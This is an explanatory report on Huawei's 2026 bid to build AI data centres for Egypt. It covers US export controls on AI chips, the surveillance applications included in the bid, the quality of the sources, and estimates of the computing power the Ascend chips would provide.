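# Huawei's AI chip bid in Egypt and the US–China contest over computing in the Middle East and Africa

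## What are AI chips, and how can one country limit another's access to them?

Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company, has bid to build artificial-intelligence (AI) data centres for the Egyptian government. The bid became public in August 2026. The Next Web's *Huawei bid to build Egypt’s AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling* reports that Huawei offered to supply 2,008 of its own AI chips and finish building in twelve months, and that the US State Department began trying to assemble a rival offer from the American firms Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. There is no public sign yet that any hardware has been installed.

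The bid is part of a wider competition between China and the United States to supply computing power to countries that have little of it, many of them in the Middle East and Africa. The United States competes partly through laws, which it has tightened since 2018, that limit which advanced chips Chinese firms may buy and what they may use to make their own.

### What the chips do

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor specialised for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying and adding very large tables of numbers. A general-purpose processor can do the same calculations, but far fewer at a time. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) lead the world market. Huawei's competing family is called Ascend.

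An AI chip's usefulness depends on how many calculations it completes per second and how much data it can move on and off the chip in that time (its memory bandwidth), according to McGuire in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. US regulators express calculating speed as total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800.

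Whether speed or bandwidth matters more depends on the work. Training needs both. It creates or adapts a model by processing an enormous body of text or other data and adjusting the model's internal numbers, and a big training run occupies thousands of chips at once for weeks or months. Inference runs a finished model to answer requests. Each request takes much less calculation, but the chip has to keep fetching the model's numbers from memory, so bandwidth is often the tighter limit. A chip that is a poor choice for training can therefore still be reasonable for inference. Huawei's bid provides for both kinds of work. iAfrica reported that one of Huawei's data-centre directors predicted inference would overtake training in total computing power by 2026. Huawei sells data centres, so it has a commercial interest in that forecast.

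Large models do not fit on a single chip, so engineers use a fast network to link many chips into a cluster that works on one job. The chips constantly exchange partial results, and a slow link leaves expensive processors idle. US export controls have therefore covered link speed. After Washington restricted Nvidia's A100 and H100 in 2022, Nvidia made versions for China with the chip-to-chip connection cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The slower connection kept these versions under the export limit until Washington tightened the rules a year later.

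A shortage of memory can also limit production. The fastest AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. McGuire cites an estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei could obtain up to 1.5 million Ascend processor dies (the bare pieces of silicon) in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it lacked memory for the rest.

AI chips are of little use to a government without a data centre that has enough power and cooling to run them. A thousand H100s and their servers draw somewhat more than a megawatt, and almost all of that power turns into heat that the cooling system must remove. Huawei also sells data centre infrastructure. In April 2026, at a summit in Egypt, it released a reference design for AI data centres in northern Africa, according to Arab Finance's *Huawei unveils North Africa AI strategy at AI Data Center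 Innovation Summit* (2026), which drew on a company press release.

### Why software ties a buyer to a supplier

Programmers rarely write instructions for an AI chip directly. They work in a general framework, most often PyTorch, which runs on the chip through lower-level software supplied by the chipmaker. Nvidia's software is CUDA, released in 2007, which includes a programming system and large libraries of ready-made routines for the operations AI models use most. Nvidia builds CUDA for its own chips. Nearly two decades of code, bug fixes and university courses have accumulated around it, so an engineer who hits a problem can usually find someone who has already solved it.

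Huawei's counterpart to CUDA for Ascend chips is CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks), which sits beneath either PyTorch or Huawei's own framework, MindSpore. CANN is younger than CUDA and has far fewer users outside China. Engineers can often move a standard PyTorch model to Ascend through an adapter with modest changes, but they have to rewrite code hand-tuned for CUDA and retest its speed and accuracy. Huawei announced in 2025 that it would publish CANN's source code. This may attract outside developers, but it does not by itself make up for CANN's fewer years of use.

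CUDA makes it hard for Huawei to win customers who already run Nvidia chips, but a customer who starts out on Huawei's CANN gains reasons to stay. Adeli (2026), in *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race*, argues that the firm providing the chips may go on to provide technical support, maintenance, upgrades and the next generation of hardware, so a government could depend on it for years. This is plausible, though the degree of dependence surely varies. A ministry that runs a common downloadable model could change suppliers with some trouble, but the change would be much harder for one that has trained its own models and written its own low-level code.

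### Chips, cloud services, models and applications

Hardware is only one of the things a country can buy from China or America. It helps to separate four layers:

- **Chips**, which the buyer owns and houses in a data centre.
- **Cloud services**, where the buyer rents computing time on machines that somebody else owns and runs, possibly in another country.
- **Models**, the trained systems themselves. Some are available only as a paid service. Others are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and run them on their own machines.
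- **Applications**, the finished products that officials or citizens use, such as a chatbot for a tax office or software that searches camera footage.

The layers can come from different countries. A government could run a Chinese open-weight model on Nvidia chips in an American company's cloud and put a locally written application on top. The layers also create different kinds of dependence. The owner of a chip can keep using it after a dispute with the supplier, at least until parts fail or the software goes out of date, whereas a cloud customer can lose access the same day. Governments that speak of "sovereign AI" want computing, data or models under their own control, but sellers apply the phrase to arrangements that offer very different degrees of control.

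Both sides want to sell AI chips together with the software and services that run on them. Huawei already has a cloud site in Egypt, where it offers industry-specific language models, and the company said in iAfrica that its cloud supports more than 500 AI applications worldwide. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promoted the export of a full "stack" of hardware, models, software, applications and standards.

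### Limits on selling American chips

An export licence is a government's permission to ship a controlled product to a given country or buyer. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the licences for AI chips. In October 2022 it barred exports to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's A100 or better, and it has changed the terms often since. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes three aims behind the early rules: to deny China advanced AI chips, to stop it from making or finding substitutes, and to limit the damage to American firms by letting them keep selling weaker products.

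A licence requirement can amount to a ban or allow some sales, depending largely on how officials review applications. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters still needed a licence, but it became considerably easier to get.

For the rest of the world, the rules depend largely on country groups. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* sorts countries into lettered groups with numbered columns, and a country can appear in several. Group D contains countries that raise particular concerns, with D:1 covering national security, D:4 missile technology, and D:5 countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Group A:5 contains close partners that face fewer licence requirements. Most countries, whether or not they are friendly to the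 US, are also in the broad Group B.

Under the rule in force since 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to destinations in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Egypt and Saudi Arabia are both in D:4, so an American offer of such chips to Cairo would need approval from both the US and Egypt. Kenya is in neither Group D nor Group A:5, and its location alone does not trigger the requirement. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule itself, added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the destinations covered because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will pass chips on to China. In the rule, AI chips are called "super intelligence" chips, the US government's current official term. A country's status can change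 quickly. In July 2026 the Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on chip exports to the United Arab Emirates, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, and the country is now in Group A:5.

US chip restrictions depend on a buyer's nationality as well as its location. Liu (2026), in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, reported that US rules already kept the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese firms from freely buying advanced chips before Washington issued guidance restating this. Beijing criticised the guidance, while lawyers saw it as more a clarification than a new restriction.

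Renting was long a large exception to the controls. BIS held in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Chinese companies could therefore rent chips in a third country even when they could not import them. The November 2026 rule narrows this exception. It requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre if the exporter knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country. That is equivalent to about 760 H100s, so small rentals remain possible. The rule also repealed an earlier, never-enforced control on the parameters of advanced AI models. Of the four layers, chips are the most tightly controlled.

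### Limits on what Huawei can make

A separate set of controls restricts what Huawei needs to make its own chips. It begins with the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of organisations to which nobody may supply controlled US technology without a licence. BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) added Huawei in May 2019, citing an indictment that accused the company of violating US sanctions on Iran. The same notice listed 68 Huawei affiliates outside the United States, including one in Cairo, and set a presumption that applications for licences to supply any of them would be denied.

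At first, Huawei could still order chips of its own design from foreign factories. In 2020 BIS closed that route by extending its rules to any firm that used American technology or equipment to make chips for Huawei. The main supplier affected was TSMC of Taiwan, the world's leading contract chipmaker. Huawei had to turn to factories in China, and Washington and its allies then restricted the machines those factories could buy. According to CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, the Dutch government's block on the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, should in principle keep Chinese factories from making the newest generations of chips. In December 2024 BIS extended its controls to more chipmaking equipment and to high-bandwidth memory.

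These controls have slowed Huawei without stopping it. According to McGuire, China's main chipmaker, SMIC, makes chips at the 7-nanometre generation, which Nvidia last used for a chip it released in 2020. But he reports that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. The Congressional Research Service notes that some factories with ties to Huawei were never on the Entity List, and that some critics expect the controls to encourage China to build its own industry faster. China was already pursuing self-reliance before the controls began, so that effect is hard to measure.

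The limits on manufacturing affect third countries because they reduce the number of chips Huawei has left to export. Writing after Washington's December 2025 decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, McGuire thought it unlikely that China would spare scarce domestic chips for data centres abroad. The Egyptian bid seems to conflict with that forecast, although it does not show that Huawei will deliver the chips.

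### How American law can apply to a sale between two other countries

American export law can apply to goods outside the United States. BIS's *Guidance on reexports* (2015) describes several ways this can happen. Goods made in an American factory remain under US rules however many times they change hands. Foreign goods can be covered if they contain more than a set share of controlled American parts. They can also be covered if they are the "direct product" of American technology, even if they contain no American parts and have never entered the United States.

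The United States limits access to AI chips mainly through the direct-product rule, because almost every advanced chip factory outside China depends on American tools or software. Under BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* (2024), essential equipment in a plant, including testing equipment, can bring the plant's output within the rule.

Suppose a distributor in Dubai has servers containing Nvidia chips made in Taiwan and wants to sell them to a ministry in Cairo. The chips fall under US law through the direct-product rule, and sending them to Egypt requires a licence. The distributor also has to check whether the buyer or the intended use triggers further restrictions. If the buyer were Huawei's listed affiliate in Cairo, BIS would presume that the licence should be refused. A distributor who ignored these rules could be fined or lose the right to receive American exports. The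 second penalty gives the rules force abroad, since few technology firms can manage without American products.

Sales by Huawei itself are harder for the US to block. The Entity List restricts what others may supply to Huawei but does not, on its own, forbid a foreign government from buying from the company. The US warning of May 2025 against using Ascend chips is based on General Prohibition 10, which bars dealing in goods known to have been made or moved in violation of US export controls.

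### Why both governments want the business

BIS (2026) described the United States as "committed to promoting the global adoption of American technology" while keeping sensitive technology from uses that threaten its security. The AI Action Plan offered American technology to countries that join "America's AI alliance", wording that makes the political purpose fairly clear. Companies talk more about revenue. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the export controls a "failure" that had cost American firms billions of dollars in sales (Fortune, 2025), though Nvidia had an obvious interest in looser rules.

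China's stated semiconductor policy, which dates from 2014, aims to build a world-leading industry by 2030 and reduce reliance on other countries. Exports would help by bringing in revenue and adding users of Huawei's CANN software, and having more users would give Huawei more say over technical standards. Huawei presents its role in Egypt as supplying infrastructure, and one of its executives there compared cloud computing to the public power grid.

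American and other outside analysts claim that China also seeks political influence. Adeli argues that whoever builds Egypt's government data centres will gain lasting influence over how the state runs, because the systems would support military, surveillance and civil-registry work. Part of the worry is that suppliers, including American ones, could gain access to data. That risk depends on the contract, because a company that operates a data centre or maintains it remotely has far more opportunity to see the data than one that only delivers the chips.

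## What did Huawei offer Egypt, and how did Washington respond?

Almost all public knowledge of Huawei's offer comes from a single story that Bloomberg published on 26 August 2026. The story's lead reporter, Mackenzie Hawkins, had reviewed documents and spoken to people familiar with the matter, according to The Next Web. Other outlets then translated or condensed the story. One of the fullest versions is the Arabic article *"هواوي" تعرض على مصر بناء مراكز ذكاء اصطناعي.. وواشنطن تتحرك* (2026) in the Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah.

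### What was in the bid

Huawei answered Egypt's call for bids in August, according to Al-Monitor's *Xi makes first Egypt visit in decade* (2026). It proposed using 1,408 chips from its new Ascend 950 series to build a cloud for training AI models, and another 600 chips for two inference clusters. The 2,008 chips would provide roughly the computing power of a few hundred of Nvidia's best chips.

Huawei did not commit to a model for the 600 inference chips, which could be from the 950 series or the older 910B. If they were 910Bs, three in ten of Egypt's chips would belong to an earlier generation. Using older chips for inference might be a sensible way to save money. Leaving the choice open might also mean that Huawei was unsure how many of its newest chips it could spare.

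The documents set out Huawei's twelve-month plan for building the infrastructure. Huawei has no publicly known Ascend exports to support that timeline, and this sale would be the first if completed.

Neither The Next Web nor Channel Insider's *Huawei Bids for Egypt AI Data Center as US Weighs Counteroffer* (2026) gives a price. Among the commentary, theCUBE Research's *Sovereignty just acquired a pyramid-shaped target*, published in early September, makes the strongest claim about financing. It argues that finance will decide the contest because Egypt is short of dollars and Huawei's offer is in a currency Egypt can obtain. The point about dollars is reasonable, but the article cites no document for the currency of the bid, and its author's firm sells assessments of this kind of risk.

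Some accounts describe a 102-page proposal, but Al-Eqtisadiah more precisely calls it a slide presentation. Companies use slides to show what they can sell, and a buyer may contract for only some of it. Nobody outside the negotiations can yet tell which functions in the presentation Egypt requested and which Huawei added on its own initiative.

### Surveillance and military uses

The data centres would serve Egypt's military, surveillance and other public services, according to Business Today Egypt's *Huawei pitches Egypt on AI data center with advanced chips* (2026). Huawei's partner for the applications is iFlytek, a Chinese company best known for speech recognition. The United States put iFlytek on the Entity List in 2019 over its alleged role in the repression of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, and Human Rights Watch has documented that it supplied voice-identification technology to China's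 Ministry of Public Security. iFlytek already runs its own AI model on Huawei's Ascend hardware, according to theCUBE Research, so the two companies can offer Egypt a combination they have used in China.

Their presentation covers recognizing vehicles and people using Egypt's national population database. It also includes broader "situation awareness" systems, on a platform advertised as giving a "one screen panoramic view of the city". One slide shows the insignia of the Ministry of Public Security among examples of "basic video applications". This suggests that the companies were presenting Chinese police systems as a model, but it is not evidence that the ministry has any part in the bid.

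The link to the population database is probably the most consequential item on this list. In a typical recognition system, software finds a face in a camera image, converts it into a string of numbers and searches a database for the closest match. Police who search a watchlist can identify only the people on it, but with a register of the whole population they could in principle identify almost anyone who walks past a camera, provided the register holds usable photographs.

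They would also get many more false matches. Suppose, for illustration, that the software mistakes one person for another once per million comparisons. Searching a 10,000-person watchlist would then produce about one false match per hundred searches. Searching 100 million records, somewhat fewer than Egypt has people, would produce about a hundred false matches per search. Engineers can reduce that number by requiring a closer match, but the system will then miss more true matches.

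These uses raise the stakes of the sale, partly because of the access that a supplier's engineers gain. A Wall Street Journal investigation cited by theCUBE Research found that Huawei technicians had helped the governments of Uganda and Zambia intercept encrypted messages and track political opponents, but found no evidence that Huawei's leadership or Beijing had directed this. Le Monde reported in 2018 that computers at the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which Huawei had helped to equip, had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years. Everyone involved denied it, and no public evidence has settled how the transfers might have worked. The findings from Uganda and Zambia seem more relevant to Egypt because those governments were the customers and the people at risk were their own citizens.

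Egyptian law would offer those citizens little protection. Its data protection law exempts national security bodies, and theCUBE Research expected enforcement of the rest of the law to begin only around November 2026. A police or military database could therefore fall outside the law, no matter who supplied the chips.

Egypt could also find it hard to change suppliers. Adeli and theCUBE Research both include the civil registry, the state's record of births, marriages, deaths and identities, among the systems that Huawei's data centres would support. theCUBE Research argues that a government can replace ordinary business software far more easily than a registry. That argument applies if the registry itself moves onto Huawei's machines. If the registry stayed on separate equipment and a recognition system only sent it queries, Egypt would be much freer to replace Huawei later. It is unclear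 from public accounts of the bid which design Huawei proposed.

The surveillance functions also create an awkward choice for the United States, whose companies could offer to support the same uses or refuse and perhaps lose the contract. Bloomberg found it unclear which applications an American offer would include and whether Washington would restrict any of them. Washington could do so through the export licences that AI chips for Egypt have required since 2023. theCUBE Research asserts that neither bidder limits use, but there was no American bid to inspect when it made that claim.

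### How good is the evidence?

The bid is very likely real. Bloomberg's details come from documents as well as people, and they are specific, down to the contents of one slide. A State Department spokesperson answered questions about the story on the record and did not dispute that the bid existed.

This account comes from one newsroom, Bloomberg, and describes papers that the public cannot examine. Huawei declined to comment, and iFlytek and Egypt's foreign ministry did not respond to Bloomberg's questions. Some of the sources asked for anonymity because the talks were private. They may have had their own reasons for speaking a few days before the Chinese president arrived in Cairo, but there is no evidence of what those reasons were. The dozens of later articles add little confirmation because most rely on the same story.

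Some of the copies have also introduced mistakes. The 600 additional chips are for inference, but Business Today Egypt wrote that they were for a system "designed to control AI models as they are developed". Adeli attributes the news to a tender document in Cairo, whereas Bloomberg relied on several documents and on interviews. The syndicated text is more reliable than the summaries on the contents of the bid.

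The words "test" and "trial", which often come up in discussions of the case, are a more serious source of confusion. Al-Eqtisadiah and Adeli both use "test" figuratively, to describe a commercial and political contest. Al-Eqtisadiah writes that the outcome will test the capabilities of Huawei's chips, the Trump administration's semiconductor diplomacy and Egypt's ability to balance two technological systems. One of its subheadings describes Egypt as testing world demand for the chips. Adeli calls the tender a test of Egypt's geopolitical orientation.

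In a real hardware trial, Egypt would borrow or buy a small number of Ascend servers, run its own models on them, and measure their speed, power consumption and failure rate before ordering more. Neither The Next Web nor Channel Insider mentions such a trial, and there is no public evidence that one has happened. Huawei's cloud site in Egypt, open since 2024 according to theCUBE Research, gives Egyptian customers some experience of the company as a supplier but little evidence of how well a cluster of 950-series chips would perform.

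### The search for an American offer

The Trump administration learned of Huawei's bid before the public did. The State Department then contacted American companies, including Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft, about forming a consortium to make a competing offer. Bloomberg's first story on the bid already reported this outreach, so theCUBE Research cannot be quite right that American engagement increased only after the bid became public.

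None of the three companies said that it would take part. Microsoft declined to comment, and Nvidia and AMD did not respond. A State Department spokesperson gave no details about a consortium, but said Egypt was "one of dozens of countries with whom we are speaking" about American leadership in AI. The department also pointed to the American AI Exports Program, a government program that promotes American technology abroad. It would not say whether federal money was available for Egypt, according to The Next Web. It is unclear whether American officials reminded Cairo of their May 2025 warning against using Ascend chips.

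An American consortium would have been harder to organise than Huawei's bid. Huawei makes the chips, networking equipment and cloud software, and needed a partner mainly for the applications. Nvidia and AMD sell competing chips, so they would have had to divide the work or let one of them supply most of it. Someone would also have had to build and finance the data centre. American companies had little reason to have such a plan ready, since they had not traditionally targeted the Egyptian market and the administration had not made Egypt a priority in its AI diplomacy.

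It is uncertain whether the Americans ever filed a formal bid. On 27 August, Channel Insider reported that nobody had confirmed one and that Egypt had not announced a winner. In early September, theCUBE Research still described the American counter-offer as outreach. On 13 September, Lee (2026) wrote in *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*, an article for the US-based Arabic news outlet Alhurra, that Washington had "responded with a rival offer". Lee does not identify a bidder, a price or a number of chips, and may have been loosely describing the State Department's effort. Without those details, the evidence supports only the claim that Washington tried to organise a rival bid.

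After the Chinese president's visit, Egypt's communications minister, Raafat Hindi, met a group of American data centre developers. According to Telecompaper's *Egypt meets Heka Data and US consortium over integrated data centre*, Ahmed El-Hefny, chairman of Heka Data, led the delegation, and they discussed a large data centre and AI hub that would use Egypt's undersea cables. The article does not connect the group with the State Department, with Nvidia, AMD or Microsoft, or with the tender that Huawei answered, but the word "consortium" may have led readers to confuse this meeting with the missing bid.

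Egyptian officials have also continued to talk to Huawei. On 13 October the national telecoms regulator and the company discussed cooperation on digital infrastructure and AI, according to Al-Dostor's *"القومي للاتصالات" وهواوي يبحثان التعاون في تطوير البنية التحتية الرقمية والذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). The meeting suggests the relationship survived the publicity, but does not show where the tender stands.

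### Xi Jinping's visit to Cairo

Huawei's strategy in each country largely reflects Beijing's diplomatic relations there, a person familiar with the company's approach told Bloomberg. Chinese diplomats had been promoting AI in Egypt before the bid became public. On 23 July, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, told his Egyptian counterpart that China was ready to deepen cooperation in trade, military affairs and AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese FM says China ready to deepen trade, AI cooperation with Egypt* (2026). Beijing announced President Xi Jinping's trip the day Bloomberg published its story.

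Xi arrived on 1 September for his first visit to Egypt in a decade. He held talks with President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi the next day, and the two governments signed five formal agreements and more than 20 other documents. Tabikha (2026), in *Egypt and China take united stance on Nile water, Palestine and Taiwan*, reported that these covered subjects including the digital economy, semiconductors, shipbuilding and the Suez Canal Economic Zone.

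China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with President Abdel Fattah El-Sisi of Egypt* (2026) lists AI among the subjects of the documents that the two presidents watched their officials sign, but the Egyptian Presidency's *President El-Sisi Holds Talks with China's President Xi Jinping at Al-Ittihadiya Palace* (2026) does not mention AI. The closest match in Business Today Egypt's *Egypt & China sign 5 agreements to expand strategic cooperation* (2026) is an agreement on "information technology" between Egypt's communications ministry and China's National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. This is probably the document that Beijing described as an AI agreement, although neither government has confirmed it.

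The two presidents were more explicit in their joint statement, which the Egyptian side published as *Egypt-China Joint Communiqué on the Further Deepening of their Comprehensive Strategic Partnership* (2026). They encouraged companies from both countries to work on joint AI projects and agreed to expand cooperation in cloud computing, data centres, semiconductors and cybersecurity. Egypt also praised China's initiative to launch a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The Chinese version, in Shangyou News's *中埃联合声明（全文）* (2026), contains the same commitments. Neither version mentions Huawei, iFlytek, Ascend chips or the tender.

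The presidents also promised closer cooperation between their police and security services. The examples in the communiqué are organised crime, extradition and counterterrorism. It does not mention cameras or population databases, so it gives little reason to link the promise to the surveillance functions in Huawei's bid.

The visit gave Huawei favourable political conditions, and the language on data centres was broad enough to cover its project, but the visit did not produce a public contract. China even praised Egypt's principle of "strategic balance", a phrase Egyptian officials use for keeping good relations with rival powers. Lee reported that soon after Xi left, Egypt announced a $1 billion data centre that would use Nvidia's technology.

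## How much computing would the offer provide, and can Huawei supply it?

The 2,008 chips in Huawei's bid would do about as much arithmetic as 300 to 400 of Nvidia's current top processors, so the press estimate of "a few hundred" is about right. Huawei makes enough chips to fill the order, but it is less clear whether it would give Egypt priority, because Chinese customers want far more of these chips than it can yet produce.

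### The specifications

Chipmakers state speed in petaflops (thousands of trillions of operations a second). The figure depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. Shorter numbers are quicker to process but less exact. Developers have mostly trained models with 16-bit numbers and increasingly use 8-bit ones, while 4-bit numbers are mainly for inference. A fair comparison between two chips must use the same number length.

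The figures for the 950 series come from Xu (2025), one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, who announced two versions of the chip in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*. They share a processor design but have different memory. The 950PR has cheaper, slower memory and suits the stage of inference in which a model processes the user's prompt. The 950DT has faster memory and suits training and the stage of inference in which the model generates its answer. The Next Web reports that Huawei is offering Egypt the 950DT.

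Xu gave no speed for a single 910C, but said that 384 of them together deliver up to 300 petaflops, or about 0.78 each. A 910C consists of two 910Bs in one package, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025), so the 910B figures below are half of the 910C's. The table also includes Nvidia's H100, the usual standard of comparison, and the B300, Nvidia's top chip in wide use. Some of the B300 figures are approximate because they rest on an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing.

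| Chip | 16-bit speed (petaflops) | 8-bit speed | 4-bit speed | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Link speed, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 0.39 | none | none | 64 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 0.4 TB/s |
| Ascend 910C | 0.78 | none | none | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 0.8 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | not stated | 1 | 2 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | 2 TB/s |
| Nvidia H100 | 0.99 | 1.98 | none | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s |
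| Nvidia B300 | about 2.5 | about 5 | 13.5 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s |

The unusual number of training chips, 1,408, is probably a clue to which product Huawei was offering. Its largest system for the 950DT, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, holds 64 chips in each computing cabinet, so 1,408 chips would fill exactly 22 cabinets. The 600 inference chips are not a multiple of 64, but they are a multiple of eight, a common number of chips for an ordinary AI server. This could be a coincidence. If not, Huawei was offering Egypt part of its flagship system, which it had not scheduled for release until the last quarter of 2026.

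### From Ascend chips to Nvidia chips

Suppose first that all 2,008 chips are 950DTs. At 8 bits, each does 1 petaflop:

- 2,008 × 1 = 2,008 petaflops
- 2,008 ÷ 1.98 ≈ 1,015 H100s
- 2,008 ÷ 5 ≈ 400 B300s

At 4 bits the Ascend chips double their speed, but the B300 gains more:

- 2,008 × 2 = 4,016 petaflops
- 4,016 ÷ 13.5 ≈ 300 B300s

Matching the whole order would take even fewer of Nvidia's next chip, Rubin. Epoch AI's comparison implies about 35 petaflops per Rubin at 4-bit precision, so around 115 would be enough.

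If the 600 inference chips are 910Bs, the total is roughly 950 H100s, or 380 B300s, only 7% less than before. The 910B cannot process 8-bit floating-point numbers directly, so it is easiest to convert each group of chips into H100s at the precision it supports. The 1,408 950DTs equal about 711 H100s at 8 bits, and the 600 910Bs equal about 236 at 16 bits.

The loss is so small because the newer chip, the 950DT, is no faster at arithmetic than the 910C. It has about half the speed of an H100, while the 910C has more than three quarters. McGuire noticed this when Huawei published its plans, and suggested that Chinese factories might be struggling to make high-performing chips at scale. The 950DT does have more memory bandwidth than the 910C and a much faster link between chips.

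The order looks larger when measured by memory bandwidth. Together, 2,008 950DTs could move about 8,000 terabytes a second, as much as 1,000 B300s. Since bandwidth often limits how fast a model writes its answers, the order could be considerably more useful for running a chatbot than "a few hundred" suggests. The choice of inference chip matters a lot here, because the 600 inference chips would have a combined bandwidth of 2,400 terabytes a second as 950DTs but only 960 as 910Bs.

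Nobody has published a reliable price for the 950DT, but Epoch AI assumes about $20,000, compared with $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, Huawei's 2,008 chips would cost around $40 million, excluding servers, networking and buildings. Egypt could buy the same arithmetic capacity from Nvidia for $12 million to $16 million, but matching the bandwidth of Huawei's chips would also cost about $40 million.

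### Why real performance falls below the peak

These calculations use peak speeds, which assume that a chip never has to wait for data. McGuire cites a finding by researchers at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, that the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, although its peak speed is 79% of the H100's. If the 950DT fell short by the same proportion, Egypt's order would provide as much computing as about 770 H100s.

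Software accounts for much of the difference in performance between two systems with similar specifications. Epoch AI cites a test in which one rack of Nvidia chips produced nearly five times as much text per second after engineers changed only the inference program. The performance Egypt got would therefore depend heavily on who set up its machines, and few engineers outside China have experience with Huawei's CANN software.

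Buyers also cannot be sure that a chip sold as a 950 matches the announced design. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) reports that Huawei sells many weaker variants because too few of its processor dies and memory stacks meet the full specification. Shan and Patel tested a 950PR with 28 main computing cores, compared with 36 in the full design. That ratio would cut the 4-bit speed from 2 petaflops to 1.56, the figure Tom's Hardware reported for the Atlas 350, a card Huawei sells with the 950PR. A similar cut to Egypt's chips would reduce the order from the equivalent of 300 B300s to about 230. Egypt could receive these weaker variants if its contract named only the "950 series".

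The best evidence of how the 950DT works in practice came on 1 December 2026, when DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend chips. DeepSeek said the system was already handling substantial traffic from real users, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Its speeds over two hours were good for a commercial service. The typical request received the first piece of its answer in 277 milliseconds, and the model then wrote about 138 tokens (fragments of words) per second for each user.

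However, they depend partly on reusing earlier processing. Requests averaged about 98,000 tokens of input, but DeepSeek had already processed and stored 97.2% of it, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026). The chips had to process only about 2,800 new tokens per request. This storage helps a chatbot that keeps returning to the same long conversation, but it would help an office that submits a different file every time much less. At the rate DeepSeek reported, processing 98,000 new tokens would take nearly four seconds of one chip's full capacity.

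DeepSeek released the code under a licence that lets anyone use it, so an Egyptian operator could start from the same software. But DeepSeek's December figures cover only inference, and most of Huawei's offer to Egypt is for training, where Ascend's record is weaker. Epoch AI says DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model, R2, on Ascend chips, failed to complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia. This was before the 950DT, and Huawei may have fixed the problems since, but the December figures do not show whether it has.

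### What Egypt could do with the machines

The training cluster could easily handle adapting existing models. Further training of a 70-billion-parameter open-weight model on 100 billion tokens of Arabic text and government documents would take a little over a day. This estimate uses the common rule of thumb that training takes six operations per parameter (adjustable number) for each token of text. It also assumes that the 1,408 chips sustain 30% of their peak 8-bit speed, which would be a respectable result. Egypt could repeat such a run many times to try different data.

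The cluster could even train a model of that size from scratch. Training on 15 trillion tokens would occupy it for about six months and probably produce a worse model than those Egypt could download for free. That would be a poor use of scarce machines unless the government had strong reasons to control every stage of training.

Egypt's cluster would be too small to train frontier models, the most capable of their time. OpenAI used about 25,000 GPUs to train GPT-4, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, and common estimates put the training at around 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Egypt's cluster would need a year and a half to train that 2023 model. According to McGuire, the computing used for frontier training runs grows 4.2-fold each year. If that rate has continued, a 2026 run would take the cluster about a century.

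For inference, memory is the main limit on which models would fit. A very large open-weight model with 700 billion parameters takes up about 700 gigabytes at 8 bits. Eight 950DTs have 1,152 gigabytes, enough for the model and its users' requests, so 600 chips could run 75 copies. Eight 910Bs have only 512 gigabytes, so Egypt would need at least twelve for each copy, and more likely sixteen. With sixteen per copy, 600 chips could run 37 copies, and each would be slower. Epoch AI assumes that the first 950DTs will mostly have 96 gigabytes of memory instead of 144. Eight of those would hold the same model but leave little memory for requests.

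### What limits Huawei's production

Huawei designs the Ascend chips, and SMIC now makes most of the silicon. SemiAnalysis describes SMIC's yield, the share of dies on each wafer that work, as poor. This is partly because of die size, since a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI calculates that a process yielding 70% for a 137-square-millimetre phone processor would yield only 12% for an 800-square-millimetre die.

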